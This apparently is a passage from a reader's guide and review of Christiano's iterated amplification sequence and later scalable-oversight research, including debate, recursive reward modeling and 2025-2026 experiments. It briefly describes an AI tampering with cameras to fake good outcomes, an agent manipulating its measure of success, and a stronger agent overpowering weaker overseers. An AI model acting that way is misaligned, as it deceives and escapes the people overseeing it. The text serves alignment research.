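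Since nobody could rate every candidate, models learn to imitate human judgements during the search. People then label the second set using the best instructions, and a final model learns from their labels. Its answers should be close to what people would say if they had learned from all the data themselves.

Dogs are an easy case, but instructions that held everything a capable model knew would be far too long for anyone to read. Barnes suggested using amplification or debate to help people find the relevant passages. Some knowledge, such as what a model has learned about how proteins fold, may be impossible to put into words. Another option is to replace the text with a neural network whose parts have labels such as "this part detects dogs' ears". But somebody would have to make sure that a part labelled "husky detector" was not really detecting snow.

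Imitative generalization therefore continues iterated amplification more than it replaces it. Christiano wrote that the two rest on very similar assumptions, and that HCH, the ideal tree of consultations, limits what both can do. He also said that imitative generalization does not handle every case and that he would soon write about the hardest ones. A month later, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considered an AI that plans by predicting what cameras will show. Some of its plans might tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model that made the predictions has information about the tampering, and the problem is how to get it to report that information.

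### Recursive reward modeling

DeepMind's 2018 proposal, recursive reward modeling, uses trained agents to help people evaluate the next agent. Christiano described it as another way around amplification's limits, because the overseer judges actions by their results. An agent can then act on an intuition that no person understands and be rewarded if the outcome looks good.

In a December 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano used the example of an AI that writes his emails. He could rate each email before it goes out, but an AI that had sent a hundred billion emails might know much better than he does which ones get a friendly reply. He could instead wait for the reply and rate the whole exchange, or look back after three years and ask how much the AI had contributed to the friendship. Each delay makes good choices easier for him to recognise, but also gives the AI more room to manipulate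 whatever he uses to measure success.

When agents are judged by results, a group of weaker agents has to keep a stronger one in check, and failure could be catastrophic. Christiano expected developers to combine judging results with reviewing plans in advance, and to reject plans that look dangerous. The remaining danger would be a strong agent that overpowers slightly weaker ones with a plan that looked harmless. He thought it quite plausible that this would happen only long after AI had transformed the world, but he did not want his own research to rely on that.

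### Had interest waned by 2023?

In July 2023, after OpenAI announced its "Superalignment" project, a LessWrong user wrote that research interest in debate and iterated amplification seemed to have declined a lot outside OpenAI over the previous three years. The user suspected that hidden mistakes in large arguments had made people less optimistic.

Jan Leike of OpenAI disagreed about the cause. He had never seen good reason to think the methods would scale indefinitely, and he did not expect the problem to get in the way for a while on the tasks he cared about most. OpenAI planned to continue this line of work, and he understood that many people at DeepMind and Anthropic were still optimistic about forms of debate. He added that most of those involved did not post much on LessWrong or the forum.

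Christiano went further and called decomposition, the splitting of tasks into parts, a core part of the default approach at all the laboratories. His main regret was working on it with GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model, because he now thought that work was premature. He still thought amplification or debate was unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress.

Neither man pointed to published results for iterated amplification, and both had a stake in the approach. But they knew the laboratories from the inside, while the user was judging mainly from public posts, so their account and the user's could both be right. There is clearer public evidence of work on debate. Posts that link to *Debate update* include the 2025 research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and a July 2026 report on training models to debate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable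 Oversight* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues of when debates that repeatedly split a problem remain sound despite hidden mistakes.

### What researchers did with the idea in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on supervising stronger AI systems often cite iterated amplification, but usually as background, and they tend to cite the October 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues rather than the sequence. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to apply oversight, whereas amplification is about how to apply it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) presents a procedure in which a person accepts one model's answer only if it passes a series of checks. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes a method for tasks that do not divide easily, in which specialists rule out wrong answers in their own fields.

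Seven years after the original paper, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) listed iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling among techniques that researchers had proposed but "not yet evaluated on realistic tasks".

The most relevant experiment is in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026). They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. In one condition, an AI split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to people, who could also edit its answers. The AI then split the unresolved parts further or combined the answers for a final review.

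Groups of three people working without help got 62.5 per cent of the questions right, and groups with this assistance got 64.5 per cent. The assistance lowered people's accuracy from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent on questions that Gemini, the model providing the help, got wrong when it worked alone, and raised it by 11.5 percentage points on questions Gemini got right. Out of 1,000 questions, that is roughly 50 fewer corrections of the model's errors and 70 more correct answers where the model was already right. Because an overseer is there mainly to catch errors, the lost corrections matter more than the added correct answers.

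The design may explain part of the result. On one set of questions about cultural knowledge, the AI filled in 96 per cent of the smaller answers, so people were mostly reviewing its work. Shi and colleagues also cautioned that their comparison does not show that the assistance caused the differences. They did not test Christiano's full scheme, which would have required training a new agent on the assisted answers and repeating the process. The experiment still bears on his first key hope, that an overseer with AI help can safely judge the next AI, because help from a model could make its overseer more likely to share its mistakes.

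*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) questions whether one person can answer each of the smaller questions clearly and correctly, as amplification and similar methods assume. For example, if the task is to decide whether a new AI is safe, one smaller question might be how much a particular experiment reveals about whether the AI is scheming. Experts may disagree about that too, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true for alignment research.

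Other recent results resemble iterated amplification without descending from the sequence. In 2025, Engels and colleagues studied chains of AI overseers in which each supervises a somewhat stronger one, much as in Christiano's argument by induction. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) reports that their success rate fell below 52 per cent when the system at the top was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage should win about 91 per cent of the points. The result is a warning for any scheme that builds up oversight in steps, though iterated amplification differs from a chain of overseers in that a team splits a question and trains a successor on the combined answer. Christiano said that he had introduced iterated amplification mostly as a tool for analysis, and hoped he had not made it harder for others to get credit for ideas that happened to fit it.

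### A guide for present-day readers

In 2021 someone, evidently from the forum's team, told the newcomer that the question was a very good point and promised to ask Christiano how best to update the sequence. Years later the sequence's contents page still introduced iterated amplification as "one current approach to alignment". The preface remains the best short statement of the hopes behind the method, but its claim that this was the most concrete framework available applies to 2018. Christiano's reply in the comments below the preface is the most important correction to the sequence.

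In the problem statement, "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" is still worth reading first. Christiano gave Filan almost the same definition in 2021, calling it "intent alignment". "An unaligned benchmark" explains why he wanted safe systems to be about as capable as unsafe ones. That goal is also why inaccessible information worried him so much. "The Steering Problem" is only loosely connected to the method, so it can wait. The forecasts in that essay and in "Prosaic AI alignment" are only of historical interest.

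The essays on basic intuition have lasted well. Christiano was still using HCH in 2021 to describe what his newer methods could and could not do, so a reader who skips "Humans Consulting HCH" will struggle with the later work. But that essay describes an ideal and does not indicate that a real model's ability limits how much of the tree anyone can use. "Corrigibility" corrects an argument in "Benign model-free RL", so it should come first.

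Cotra's overview and the comparison with AlphaGo Zero are enough to understand the scheme's training loop. *Debate update* is worth reading alongside "Factored Cognition" because it shows that an overseer may be unable to tell whether a question has been divided well. A newcomer won't learn from this part that the method still lacked a realistic test in 2025.

Two essays under "What needs doing" have become more useful with time. "The reward engineering problem" covers the choice between judging an action in advance and judging its results, which is also the difference between amplification and recursive reward modeling. "Capability amplification" discusses whether there might be some abilities that no team of weaker agents could ever have, and Christiano later treated inaccessible information as a concrete example.

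The posts on possible approaches are mainly for researchers. The voting in "Reliability amplification" works only if copies of an agent make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that even models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions. The errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and a group of people, and copies of a single model may well share more errors. "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance" includes the study of a model's internal workings. Christiano told Filan in 2021 that such study was a useful part of many possible plans, though really hard. "Security amplification" and "Meta-execution" are the most speculative and the easiest to skip.

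The contents page does not list any of the later work. After Christiano's reply, a reader could read *Debate update*, Barnes's explanation of imitative generalization and *Eliciting latent knowledge*, in that order. Readers who would rather start with a conversation can listen to Filan's April 2021 interview with Barnes, which covers debate and imitative generalization.
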